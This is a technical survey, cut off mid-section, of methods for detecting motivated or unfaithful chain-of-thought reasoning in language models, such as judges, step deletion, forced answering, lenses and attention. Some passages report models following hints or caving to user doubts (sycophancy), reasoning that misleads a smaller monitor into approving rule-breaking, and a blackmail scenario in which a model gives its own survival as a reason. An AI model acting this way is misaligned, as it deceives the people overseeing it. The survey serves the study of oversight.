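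How a hint changes the answer affects whether a detector that reads the text can find the bias. If the hint changes which facts the model recalls, the reasoning contains evidence of its influence, at least in principle. If the hint changes the answer directly, the model could write the same reasoning it would have written without the hint and then give the hinted answer. A detector could still notice that the reasoning and the answer don't match, unless the reasoning leaves the question open.

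The traces may be too faint to use on a single response. Macar and colleagues found that the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider, appears 30% less often when the prompt contains a hint. That difference is substantial across many responses, but a missing "Wait" in one response could just mean that the question was easy.

### Asking another model to judge

Many developers and researchers have another language model judge the reasoning. Testing how well this works requires labels that don't come from the judge. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) provides labels from two specialists in language-model reasoning, who read responses to questions on logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions and decided whether each chain of thought was faithful. For the unfaithful ones, they recorded whether the problem was a justification made up after the fact or a chain of steps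 that didn't really support the answer. These labels are readers' judgments, so they don't establish whether an answer depended on any particular hint.

Angdembay and colleagues used this benchmark to audit detectors that need only text and answer probabilities. They found that simply calling the reasoning unfaithful whenever the answer is wrong gives an AUROC of about 0.70. Of the 340 responses labelled unfaithful, 233 had wrong answers, compared with 281 of the 963 labelled faithful. This rule isn't a usable detector, since it requires the correct answer, but it is a useful baseline because a detector that scores 0.70 on this benchmark may have learned only which answers look wrong.

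None of the purpose-built scores beat a count of all the steps. Counting only the steps that don't follow from earlier ones gave 0.569, slightly less than the full count, and mapping which steps depend on which gave 0.53–0.54. Only the judge, GPT-4o-mini, did better. It read the question and the whole response, without the correct answer, and rated unfaithfulness from 0 to 100.

Angdembay and colleagues then scored correct and incorrect answers separately, so that a detector could no longer profit from spotting mistakes:

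| Detector | All answers | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every wrong answer | 0.696 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Step removal, as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |

(The judge's row covers all the labelled responses. The others cover 633 responses from two open models.)

The judge does well on correct answers and considerably worse on incorrect ones, where most of the unfaithful reasoning is. The other scores show no detectable signal on incorrect answers, though the samples are small enough to hide a modest one. Screening responses with scores that take little compute will mostly pick out wrong answers, and among those the scores can't reliably tell an honest mistake from an unfaithful argument.

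A reasonable objection to the audit is that the specialists could probably tell whether an answer was correct, which may have affected how they judged the reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues accept that this may partly explain why unfaithfulness was concentrated in wrong answers. It less easily explains why the judge performed worse within the incorrect group, since every response in that group is wrong. However, they tested only one judge, GPT-4o-mini, with one prompt. It is an old, small model, and a current frontier model might do much better.

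Good performance here also doesn't guarantee that a judge can detect hint reliance. A judge that spots bad arguments may still miss a motivated response that contains a good one. That may be why GPT-5-nano did worse than the probe on reasoning that Mirtaheri and Belkin had filtered for mentions of the hint.

Judges also score well at finding stereotypes in reasoning. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, compared six detectors on BBQ, a set of questions about members of social groups. Some questions ask, for example, who committed a crime when the passage doesn't say, and the right response is that the information is missing. An eight-billion-parameter judge reached an average F1 score of 0.84. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are biased with the share of biased cases that are flagged, and 1 is perfect.) But the reference labels came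 from Llama-3-70B, so this score measures agreement between two language models.

Their own method, BRAIN, reached 0.81. It compares the probabilities the model gives the options after reading the passage with those it gives after reading only its own reasoning. If the two are close, BRAIN treats the reasoning as agreeing with the answer. It classifies the reasoning as biased if it agrees with a biased answer or disagrees with an unbiased one. The method therefore requires knowing beforehand whether the answer is biased. A benchmark provides this information, but in ordinary use it is often what we want to find out.

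Rajwal and colleagues also tested whether biased answers come with biased reasoning. Across five small models, the correlation was positive for most kinds of bias but always below 0.6. This may mean that a detector that reads only the reasoning would miss many biased answers because their reasoning looks clean, but the low correlation could partly reflect how the answers were labeled. The researchers counted every wrong answer as biased, including ordinary mistakes, which would lower the correlation even if biased answers always came with biased reasoning.

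### Deleting steps from the reasoning

Another family of detectors edits the reasoning. The idea is that if the written steps produced the answer, deleting one of them should make the answer less likely. The version supplied with *FaithCoT-Bench* is

S = (1/T) Σ |P(a | C) − P(a | C without step i)|

where C is the chain of thought, T is its number of steps, and a is the answer the model gave. The sum runs over all the steps. A high score means that the answer depends on many of them, which is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning.

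In the audit by Angdembay and colleagues, unfaithful reasoning usually scored higher than faithful reasoning, the opposite of what the score should show (AUROC 0.349). The problem was worst for correct answers, where faithful reasoning averaged 0.230 and after-the-fact justifications averaged 0.405.

They explain this by what the model can do without the missing step. Take the planet question again, with the hint now removed from the prompt. A model that knows Jupiter has the shortest day might give B a probability of 0.95 with its full reasoning and 0.93 after losing any one of four steps. Its score is 0.02. The argument for Saturn is more fragile, because nothing else in the model supports D. If deleting its four steps lowers the probability of D by 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.35. The formula then rates the argument for Saturn as much more faithful, although the model only wrote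 it because of the expert. (If the hint stayed in the prompt, the model could take D from it again, and the score might fall.)

The score measures how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. That dependence is weaker when the model already knows the answer, and it can be strong even when the argument is made up.

Reversing the score gives a modest AUROC of 0.651, but Angdembay and colleagues chose to reverse it after seeing the labels, so the reversed score isn't fully unsupervised. They found the same inversion in their own hinted maths responses, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. This is only partly independent support, because the unmotivated responses in that test came from questions the model had already solved unaided, so we would expect them to survive deletions.

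*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found a similar reversal. It compared how much two models' answers changed when their whole chain of thought was removed, and the more faithful model's answers changed less. Using removal scores as the standard for judging other detectors could therefore favor the wrong ones.

Another weakness of edits is that their effect depends on where the inserted text comes from. Macar and colleagues tested this in scenarios where a model may blackmail someone, inserting sentences meant to change its final decision, such as doubts or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or copied from elsewhere had little effect, and the model often ignored them. Sentences that the model itself produced, when sampled repeatedly at the same point, had a much larger effect. Results from artificial edits may thus reflect how a model handles text that doesn't fit, instead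 of what the test is meant to measure.

Deletion has the opposite problem, because a model that continues writing may make the deleted point again. Macar and colleagues dealt with this by resampling until the content stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. Sentences in which the model gave its own survival as a reason for the blackmail disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed how often the model went through with it. Removing sentences that laid out the plan had a larger effect. Written reasoning can therefore mislead by omitting a hint that changed the answer or by stating a motive that had almost no effect. Resampling can reveal the second kind of error without labels, but it takes a lot of compute at 100 continuations per sentence.

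### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

Seeing the reasoning can even make a judge worse. Howe and Carroll (2025) showed this in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, using motivated reasoning that came from training. They used reinforcement learning to give Llama 3 8B Instruct tendencies such as complying with harmful requests or recommending an immediate reward over a larger later one, then tested it with a "constitution" in the prompt, a list of principles that required the opposite.

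As training went on, the model broke the constitution more often and increasingly twisted its principles to justify doing so. In one case it reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger readers and move them to combat racism. Unlike in the paired test, training gave the model a lasting preference for an outcome. Howe and Carroll also point out that such reasoning can be faithful, accurately recording how the model reached its decision, and still be unreliable evidence of whether the decision was acceptable.

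They used the original Llama 3 8B Instruct as a monitor to judge whether each response respected the constitution. They counted the violations that the monitor caught when it saw only the final answer but approved when it also saw the reasoning. This number rose during training in all five of their settings. Some of the rise may have occurred because the trained model broke the rules more often, which gave the monitor more violations to misjudge. The count also leaves out violations that the monitor caught only when it saw the reasoning, so it doesn't show that hiding the reasoning would be better overall.

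The setup also encouraged justification, because in four of the five settings the prompt asked the model to say what it thought the right response was before it worked through the constitution. When the prompt simply told the model to follow the constitution, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

A more capable monitor largely solved the problem. When Howe and Carroll used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning switched on, the chain of thought misled it in at most two of 60 cases, however long the training had lasted. The same model also rated how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the researchers independently rated 50 responses, and the model's score was within one point of the researcher's on 46 of them.

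Howe and Carroll's remaining worry is that developers often monitor large models with smaller ones to save money. Passing suspicious cases to a better monitor doesn't help if the small one doesn't flag them. One possible remedy is to run the small monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and pass on every case where the verdicts differ. This would catch all the cases Howe and Carroll counted, because they counted only those with differing verdicts. They didn't test it, so we don't know how many harmless responses it would also send to the better monitor.

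## Reading the answer before the reasoning is finished

A model that settles on an answer before it starts writing can't have got that answer from its written reasoning. If it then argues for that answer, the argument may only justify what *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls a pre-committed answer. Cox and colleagues' probes can find such answers, but training them requires activations labelled with the model's final answers. We can also read an early answer without those labels, by interrupting the model or by applying its output layer to activations from its middle layers.

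### Interrupting the model

In forced answering, we cut the chain of thought at some point and add a phrase that leaves room only for an answer letter. The model's scores for the letters, called logits, then give a probability for each option:

P(D) = exp(z_D) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)]

Here z_D is the logit for D. If the logits for A, B, C and D are 1, 3, 1 and 4, then D has a probability of 0.68 and B has 0.25. Repeating this at several points in the reasoning shows how the probability of each answer changes. Each point takes about one extra token, far less than resampling whole continuations.

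The curve shows what the model would answer if it were stopped at each point in its reasoning. An early answer doesn't establish that the model has settled, because a model that answers D when stopped halfway might have abandoned D if it had continued.

### Applying the output layer early

Forced answering reads the answer after the last layer, and a lens reads it after an earlier one. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) explains the idea behind lenses: each layer makes a small update to a running prediction of the next token, so we can decode the prediction after any layer. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described in 2020, does this with the model's own output layer:

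LogitLens(h) = W · Norm(h)

The vector h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, Norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into a logit for every token. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's real output.

Earlier layers may hold the same information in a different arrangement. Suppose, ignoring rescaling, that a vector has only two numbers, and the output layer uses the first as the logit for B and the second as the logit for D. A final vector of (2, 1) gives B a probability of 0.73. If layer 10 holds the same numbers in the opposite order, the logit lens gives D a probability of 0.73 at that layer, and we would wrongly conclude that the later layers changed the answer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports problems of this general kind. In one model, the logit lens favoured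 some vocabulary items over others until the end of the network, and it worked poorly on several other models.

The tuned lens first fits a correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = W · Norm(Ah + b)

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b to minimise KL(p_final ‖ p_lens), which measures how far the lens's probabilities are from the model's final ones and is zero when they match. In the example, the trained lens would swap layer 10's two numbers. The target is the model's own output on ordinary text, so nobody has to label motivated reasoning or supply correct answers.

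A correction trained to predict the final output may learn what the later layers usually do, and so show an answer at layer 10 that the model only reaches at layer 20. The correction also doesn't always help. *LatentLens* (2026) tested it on the vectors that represent images inside language models. Compared with the logit lens, the correction made 1.8 percentage points more of these vectors interpretable for one pair of models, and fewer for the other three pairs.

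Both lenses predict the next token, which in the middle of a chain of thought is usually an ordinary word. To get an answer letter, researchers have to cut the reasoning short and add an answer phrase, so in practice using a lens is forced answering that also reads predictions from the middle layers.

The phrase matters because it lets the model's own attention gather information spread over the earlier tokens, and the answer may not be readable from the latest token alone. In *Reasoning Theater*, linear probes that read one token at a time predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with only 32% accuracy, compared with about 25% for guessing. Probes that pooled all the tokens so far reached 88%. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, an informal write-up, found a similar pattern on Gemma-3-27B, where single-token probes stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens of chains that averaged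 260.

### Which cases the curve can separate

Suppose three questions each come with the hint "An expert indicates the answer is D," and we make the model answer at five points in its reasoning. The probabilities of D below are invented.

| Case | Answer without the hint | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated | B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Aligned | D | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
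| Resistant | B | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The resistant curve stands out, but we could already identify that case from the final answer. The motivated and aligned curves are practically the same, so they don't show whether a model starts near D because of the expert or because it knows the answer.

A motivated curve can start low and climb if the hint works gradually. The values might be 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.98. An aligned response could produce the same values if the model works out D as it writes. So neither a high start nor a steady climb is enough to identify a motivated case.

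It would help to also force an answer without the hint. If D starts with a probability of 0.80 with the hint and 0.05 without it, the hint changed the model's first answer, but if the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.79, the hint had little effect. This comparison takes two tokens instead of a second chain of thought. However, it requires knowing the hint, and it measures reliance before the reasoning, which may be quite different from reliance afterwards.

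### Early answers without a hint

Models often have an answer early in their reasoning, even when nobody has pushed them towards one. *Reasoning Theater*, from Harvard and the interpretability company Goodfire, tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU and on GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA. It forced the model to answer at each step of the reasoning. It also had a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and infer which answer the model was heading for. Each prediction counted as accurate if it matched the model's final answer.

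On MMLU, forced answers were already quite accurate at the start, while the monitor began far behind and caught up. On GPQA-Diamond, both started low and improved together, more closely for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS. The researchers summarised this as the difference between the rates at which the two accuracies rose, and did the same for probes they had trained on the models' final answers:

| Model and questions | Forced answers against monitor | Trained probes against monitor |
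|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.505 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.334 | 0.435 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.185 | 0.227 |

The columns show the same pattern, which is encouraging for forced answering because that method required no training. But the paper's best-known practical result depends on the probes. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once a probe was 95% confident cut token use on MMLU by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy.

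The size of these differences is harder to interpret. The monitor had instructions to return "N/A" unless the text showed a clear preference, which partly explains its slow start. A difference in rates would also be near zero if forced answers stayed ahead of the monitor by a constant amount, even though something would then be missing from the text throughout.

Forced answering did worse on smaller models. On versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the probes beat it for most or all of the reasoning. On the 14 and 32 billion parameter versions, its accuracy fell in the second half of the reasoning. The researchers suspect the sudden interruption creates text unlike anything the model would write itself. The poor performance on small models is a problem for research on motivated reasoning, because the models Mirtaheri and Belkin labelled have only four to eight billion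 parameters.

Other studies also find that models keep writing long after they reach an answer. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the model's trial answer first matched its final one. That probably overstates how early models settle, because a trial answer can match by luck and then change again. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) also counts how many times the answer switches, which guards against this. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine open models settled internally with when the answer appeared in their text. These points often differed, most commonly because the model went on reasoning after it had settled.

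None of this implies an improper motive. Goodfire says in its summary of *Reasoning Theater* that "performative" reasoning is not meant to suggest deception. A model may write out steps it doesn't need because its training rewarded long reasoning.

Arithmetic makes it easier to see when answers form, because researchers can control how many steps a problem needs. In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4, A = ?" and trained probes to predict each variable's value. These probes are supervised, but their labels are numbers, not judgments about motives. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its reasoning, the probes recovered B with 99.7% accuracy and A with only 54.7%. They recovered A perfectly once the model was writing. The model had apparently done the one-step sum in advance and the two-step one while writing. It also worked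 out variables that the question didn't need.

Kudo and colleagues then tested whether the early value of B affected the answer. They replaced the activations that encoded it with activations from a problem in which B was 5 instead of 6. When the model wrote its own steps, its final answer always changed from 7 to 6. When they made it keep the original steps, which gave B as 6, the answer always stayed at 7. The early value therefore affected the answer only through what the model wrote. So even when a model has part of its answer early, the written reasoning may still determine the result.

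### The tuned lens and sycophancy

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, applied the tuned lens to responses with hints. They gave six models about 3,000 questions with a correct answer and about 3,000 without one, such as everyday moral dilemmas. The hint was either the user's own view or a suggestion from a Stanford professor. For the three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, they trained a tuned lens on general text. They cut each chain of thought into ten equal parts, added the phrase "Therefore, the best answer is (" after each cut, and calculated

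ΔL = logit(answer without the hint) − logit(hinted answer)

A negative value means the model gives the hinted letter a higher probability than the other one. At −2, the hinted letter is about seven times as probable.

Feng and colleagues sorted the responses by whether the model followed the hint when it answered directly and when it reasoned first. When both answers followed the hint, the model leaned further towards it as it reasoned. When only the reasoned answer did, the model initially favoured its original answer, then drifted away from it. When reasoning corrected a direct answer that had followed the hint, the model drifted away from the hint. The researchers conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and isn't fixed by the prompt.

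The curves are weaker evidence for this than they look. Sorting responses by their direct and reasoned answers largely determines where each curve starts and ends, so a curve that starts on one side and ends on the other has to cross. The curves are also averages, so they would slope gently even if every response jumped to the hinted answer in a single step, as long as the jumps happened at different points.

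The number of responses in each group is more informative. These are the counts for the professor's hint on questions with a correct answer:

| Model | Both answers followed the hint | Only the direct answer did | Only the reasoned answer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 227 | 638 | 11 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 216 | 251 | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 113 | 232 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 158 | 64 | 194 |

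A direct answer is roughly a forced answer at 0% of the reasoning. The two differ because asking for step-by-step reasoning moved the models away from the hint before they had written anything. For Qwen, flagging every response whose direct answer follows the hint catches 227 of the 238 reasoned answers that follow it, but also flags 638 that reasoning corrected. For Claude, the same rule misses 194 of the 352 reasoned answers that follow the hint. An early reading can therefore produce many false positives on one model and miss many hint-following answers on another.

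The data can't show how well the tuned lens separates motivated from aligned cases. Feng and colleagues always hinted at an option the model had not chosen on its own, so they had no aligned cases.

### Many small nudges

Claude's 194 responses look more like the "nudged reasoning" that Macar and colleagues describe, in which a hint slightly shifts the odds of many small choices in the reasoning.

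Small shifts can add up. Suppose a model makes ten points in its reasoning and answers D if at least six of them favour D. If each point has a 40% chance of favouring D, the model answers D 17% of the time. If a hint raises that chance to 50%, the figure becomes 38%, although no single point would look out of place. (These numbers are invented too.)

Macar and colleagues based their account on an experiment in which they took reasoning written with a hint and pasted its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and one chain of thought for each of 40 MMLU questions with a professor's hint, and sampled 100 continuations after every sentence. If the hint had worked through one decisive step, the share of continuations giving the hinted answer should have jumped at that step. If the hint had produced plainly illogical reasoning,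 the model without the hint should have backtracked at once. The share usually rose gradually, which counts against both explanations.

This test shows how the hint's influence accumulates in the text, but it doesn't quite rule out an early decision. With no reasoning pasted in, the prompt is just the question without the hint, so the curve has to start at the model's ordinary rate of choosing D. A model that settled on D immediately and then built its case sentence by sentence would also produce a gradual rise. Forcing answers from the same chains with the hint left in the prompt would help to settle this. If the forced answer is D from the start, the reasoning looks like a justification for an answer already chosen, and if the two curves rise together, the hint seems to have swayed the model gradually as it reasoned.

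The missing "Wait" tokens in hinted reasoning also don't establish that the reasoning is motivated, because a lack of second thoughts seems to indicate confidence, whatever its source. In *Reasoning Theater*, MMLU responses produced without hints contained about half as many changes of direction per step when a probe was confident throughout as the other responses did.

How early the wrong answer becomes likely also depends on the kind of misleading context. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, repeated the pasting test on 40 medical chains of thought from the same model. Half had followed a made-up clinical claim and half a bare assertion that some option was correct, and none mentioned the misleading context. The chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about 35% of the way through the chain with the clinical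 claim, but only 72% of the way through with the bare assertion, which is much closer to the expert hint. Linzmayer and Elhadad note that they had no matching chains without misleading context, so the late rise may partly reflect how late the model normally reaches an answer.

These results can be reconciled with Scalena and colleagues' finding that models often move to a stable answer in a single step. They also found that the steps before that point, including provisional guesses that the model later revises, shape the answer. A hint could influence several of those earlier steps before the model abruptly settles on an answer. A detector that correctly identifies when the model commits would then still miss the steps that the hint influenced.

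If nudging is common, we can't tell whether a response is motivated from a low probability of D at the start or a sudden rise later. Comparing the whole curve with one from the same question without the hint would be more useful, but it requires a second chain of thought, which loses most of the compute saved over the paired test. We could test how well the single curve works on Mirtaheri and Belkin's motivated and aligned responses, using their labels only for the test.

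## Attention as evidence of reliance on a hint

A curve of forced answers doesn't show where an answer came from. Attention seems to show this, because it is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. If a hint in the prompt changed the answer, some attention head must have moved information from the hint to later tokens. (A head is one of several copies of the attention step in each layer, each with its own learned weights.) Every head also produces numbers showing how heavily it drew on each earlier token, and we can collect these without labels or training.

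### The attention share

A head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update token p, it compares that token's query with the key of every token i up to and including p:

a(p, i) = exp(q_p · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_p · k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over the tokens so far. The weights a(p, i) are positive and add up to 1. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. A matrix W_O then converts the total into a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream.

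The attention share on the hint is the total weight that token p gives to the hint's tokens:

S(p) = Σ a(p, i), summed over the tokens i in the hint

Suppose the hint is "An expert indicates the answer is D.", which is about eight tokens long, and we measure attention from the token at position 400. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the hint 8/400, or 2%, of its attention, so a share of 10% is five times the even share.

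*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of ratio to compare tokens at different positions. The ratio can rise even when the head gives the hint the same weight as before. If the share stays at 2% until position 2,000, for example, the ratio rises from 1 to 5. Models also tend to put a lot of attention on the first few tokens whatever those tokens are, an effect called an attention sink. If a sink takes 60% of the weight at the position where the ratio is 1, an even split of the rest gives the hint only 0.8%, so a share of 2% is high. Dang and colleagues leave out the first three tokens for this reason.

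### Heads, layers and value vectors

At each token, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 values for the share of attention given to the hint. Averaging them can hide the one that matters. If one head gives the hint 70% of its attention and every other head gives it 2%, the average is 4.1% for that head's layer and 2.07% for the whole model. Either average makes the hint look almost ignored.

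Researchers make these choices very differently. *H²R* (2026), which trains models on maths problems with earlier sub-questions and answers as hints, averages attention over the last eight layers, all heads and all the tokens of the answer. It then rescales the scores so that the most-attended token gets 1.0. This makes the plots easy to read, but a hint token can score 1.0 even in a response where no token received much attention. Other researchers measure from a single token, or keep only a few heads. Using labelled cases to pick a head would be supervision, and with 1,024 heads to choose from, some will separate a small sample well by chance.

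The weights also leave out how much a token contributes once a head has attended to it. A head can put most of its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero, which adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Value-weighted attention corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it applies to:

c(p, i) = a(p, i) × ‖W_O v_i‖

Suppose a sink gets 60% of the attention, the hint 10% and everything else 30%, and the corresponding vectors have lengths 0.1, 2 and 1. Multiplying attention by length gives contributions of 0.06, 0.20 and 0.30, so the hint's share rises from 10% to 36%.

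This is only a partial correction, because a vector's length doesn't depend on its direction. Two heads can add large vectors that cancel out, or a head can add a vector that lowers the probability of the hinted answer. We could instead measure how far the hint's contribution moves the logit for D relative to the logit for B. That captures direction, but only for the part of the effect that reaches the output without passing through later layers.

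### Reading a hint without following it

A high attention share shows that a head read the hint but, like a successful hint-recovery probe, it doesn't show that the model followed it. In the planet question, a model that writes "The expert suggests Saturn, but Jupiter's day is shorter" has to read the hint to reject it, and may well give it more attention than a model that follows the hint to D without mentioning the expert. An aligned model can also read the hint closely when the hint only agrees with an answer the model already had.

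Dang and colleagues studied what happens when a reasoning model's first guess at a question conflicts with its later reasoning, though their experiments used no hints. To find the guess, they made the model answer 64 times without reasoning. When the guesses were further from the final answer, the models reasoned for at least 21% longer, often rechecking a result they had already reached.

They then measured attention in a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 while it counted letters in words. In layers 21 to 30 of its 48 layers, attention to the question rose to more than four times its usual level when the model was about to write a word such as "Wait". Dang and colleagues suggest that attending to the question again reactivates the model's first guess. It isn't clear whether the effect extends to other layers, because they report the same trend there in their main text but no notably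 high attention to the question in their appendix.

The rise in attention could also have a cause other than bias, since rereading the question is a sensible way to check an answer. On the Chinese version of the task, direct answers were right 17.3% of the time, and answers after reasoning were right 73.3% of the time. So the high attention in these experiments came from a model that mostly changed its first guess, which makes it closer to a resistant case than a motivated one.

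To test for a causal effect, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached its first answer. The reasoning after that point became 31–53% shorter, while accuracy hardly fell on the easy tasks and rose on the harder ones. The largest gain, from 36.7% to 46.7%, was on a maths competition with only 30 questions, so it was three more correct answers. The drop in length shows that access to the question prolongs the reasoning. But deleting the whole question also removes everything the model might legitimately need to check, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the guess.

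Dang and colleagues also built a detector from attention. At the end of each sentence, they measured attention to the question in layer 21, and they stopped the reasoning if it exceeded the 95th percentile of such scores. This cut the average response from about 1,082 tokens to 494, while accuracy fell only from 73.4% to 72.9%. A supervised probe, trained to recognise when the model had reached a correct result, cut the average to about 808 tokens with 73.1% accuracy. The comparison is encouraging for an untrained score, but it covers only one dataset and the two methods detect different things. They also call their method "very preliminary" because the layer and the threshold are hard to choose.

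Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied a case closer to hints. They asked two small models factual questions, then replied with doubts such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?". They trained a probe on each head's output to tell responses that abandoned a correct answer from those that kept it. The heads with the most accurate probes attended heavily to the user's doubts, while other heads spread their attention more evenly. When the selected heads were steered along their probes' directions, Gemma-3-4B abandoned 34.4% of its correct answers, down from 40.7%, and Llama-3.2-3B abandoned 25.0%, down from 51.7%.

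This result compares heads with each other, so it shows which heads attend to the user's doubt. Those heads might attend to it just as much when the model keeps its answer as when it gives in. Genadi and colleagues also found these heads by training on labels. The heads attend to the model's own sycophantic reply as well as to the user's words, so some of that attention may be a result of giving in.

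### Indirect routes

A low attention share doesn't rule out reliance on the hint either, because the hint can affect the answer through other tokens or through earlier layers than the ones we measure.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, traced such a route. They used science questions that three models answered correctly alone but got wrong when the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)". The models answered directly, without a chain of thought. Chen and colleagues saved the residual stream at the last token from a run without the opinion, then inserted it at the same layer of a run with the opinion, a technique called patching. They measured how much of the original answer came back:

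R = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

Each Δ is the logit for the original answer minus the logit for the user's answer. If Δ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after patching, then R is 3/6, so patching has undone half of the opinion's effect.

In Llama-3.1-8B (layers 0 to 31), R began to rise around layer 12, but the logit lens showed no preference for any answer until layer 17. As a control, Chen and colleagues removed the opinion and changed the correct letter by swapping the letters of two options. In this control, patching had almost no effect before layer 17. The opinion had therefore reached the last token several layers before the model turned it into an answer. From layer 17 on, other heads retrieved the answer from the option the user had named. Without an opinion, the same heads retrieve the correct option.

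This is a problem for any score that uses only late layers. *H²R* would average over the last eight layers of this model, which come well after the heads that picked up the opinion. By then the last token already contains the opinion, so attention back to it is less necessary. A detector that covered the earlier layers might still fail on a different kind of pressure. Eight of the top ten heads that carried an opinion were the same when the questions had no answer letters, but "Are you sure?" worked through a different set. Chen and colleagues also kept only questions on which the model gave in, so their results can't show whether these heads behave differently when a model resists.

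A hint can also affect the answer through the chain of thought, which Zaman and Srivastava measured as the hint's indirect effect. If the expert hint leads the model to write that Saturn is the most flattened planet, the model can attend to that sentence when it chooses its answer, without attending to the hint at all. If the influence is spread across many sentences, as in the gradual build-up that Macar and colleagues found, any single sentence may not stand out in the attention scores either.

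We can try to follow such routes by multiplying attention weights. If the answer token gives 50% of its attention to a sentence, and the tokens of that sentence gave 20% of theirs to the hint, the indirect share is 10%. But this assumes that tokens pass on information in proportion to the attention they gave it. The tokens in the sentence about Saturn might have attended to the hint and then passed on only a fact about its shape. The calculation also tracks only how activations move, so it misses the hint's effect on which words the model wrote.

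Dang and colleagues found that the extra attention to the question at moments of rechecking shrinks as the reasoning goes on. They take this to mean that the first guess is losing its influence. They may be right, but attention to the question would also decline if later tokens attended instead to earlier reasoning that already contained information about the guess. A small supervised network could predict the first guess with over 72% accuracy from activations just before the model rechecked its work, compared with 85% from activations on the question, so some of the information does persist.

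### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating whether attention explains a model's predictions before the current generation of language models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied attention in older text classifiers. They found that attention weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. They argued that if a model would make the same prediction while attending to other words, its attention can't be the explanation for that prediction.

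Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They pointed out that an explanation needn't be the only possible one, so finding other weights that give the same output doesn't show that the model's actual weights had no effect on that output. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each prediction, without showing that a trained model would produce those altered weights.

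The reply is convincing, but it supports a weaker claim than a detector of motivated reasoning needs. Someone who wants to know what the model drew on may accept attention as a plausible account. But a detector has to establish that the answer would change without the hint, and the attention weights being part of the computation isn't enough to show that.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) checked how closely attention agrees with a direct measure of influence. They used 20 chains of thought on ten hard maths problems, from the same version of DeepSeek-R1 that Dang and colleagues used. They averaged each head's attention weights over pairs of sentences and looked for "receiver heads", whose attention is concentrated on a few earlier sentences. This requires no labels, because it depends only on how uneven a head's attention is. The heads' unevenness scores were fairly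 consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between two halves of the problems.

Bogdan and colleagues then resampled the reasoning to measure how much each sentence affected what followed. Sentences that the receiver heads attended to tended to have larger effects, but the average correlation was only 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the rankings. Even this may overstate the connection, they add, because a sentence's position in the chain affects its receiver-head score. Attention share is therefore a poor substitute for resampling, though it may help in choosing which sentences to test.

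Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2025) are more optimistic in *Attention Speaks Volumes*. They argue that attention is the natural place to look for bias because it controls how information moves between tokens. Their method, ATLAS, uses ambiguous questions about two people. In one, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the model has to choose which one was uncomfortable using the phone. The bias ratio b is the probability of the model's preferred choice divided by the probability of the other, so it is 1 when both are equally probable.

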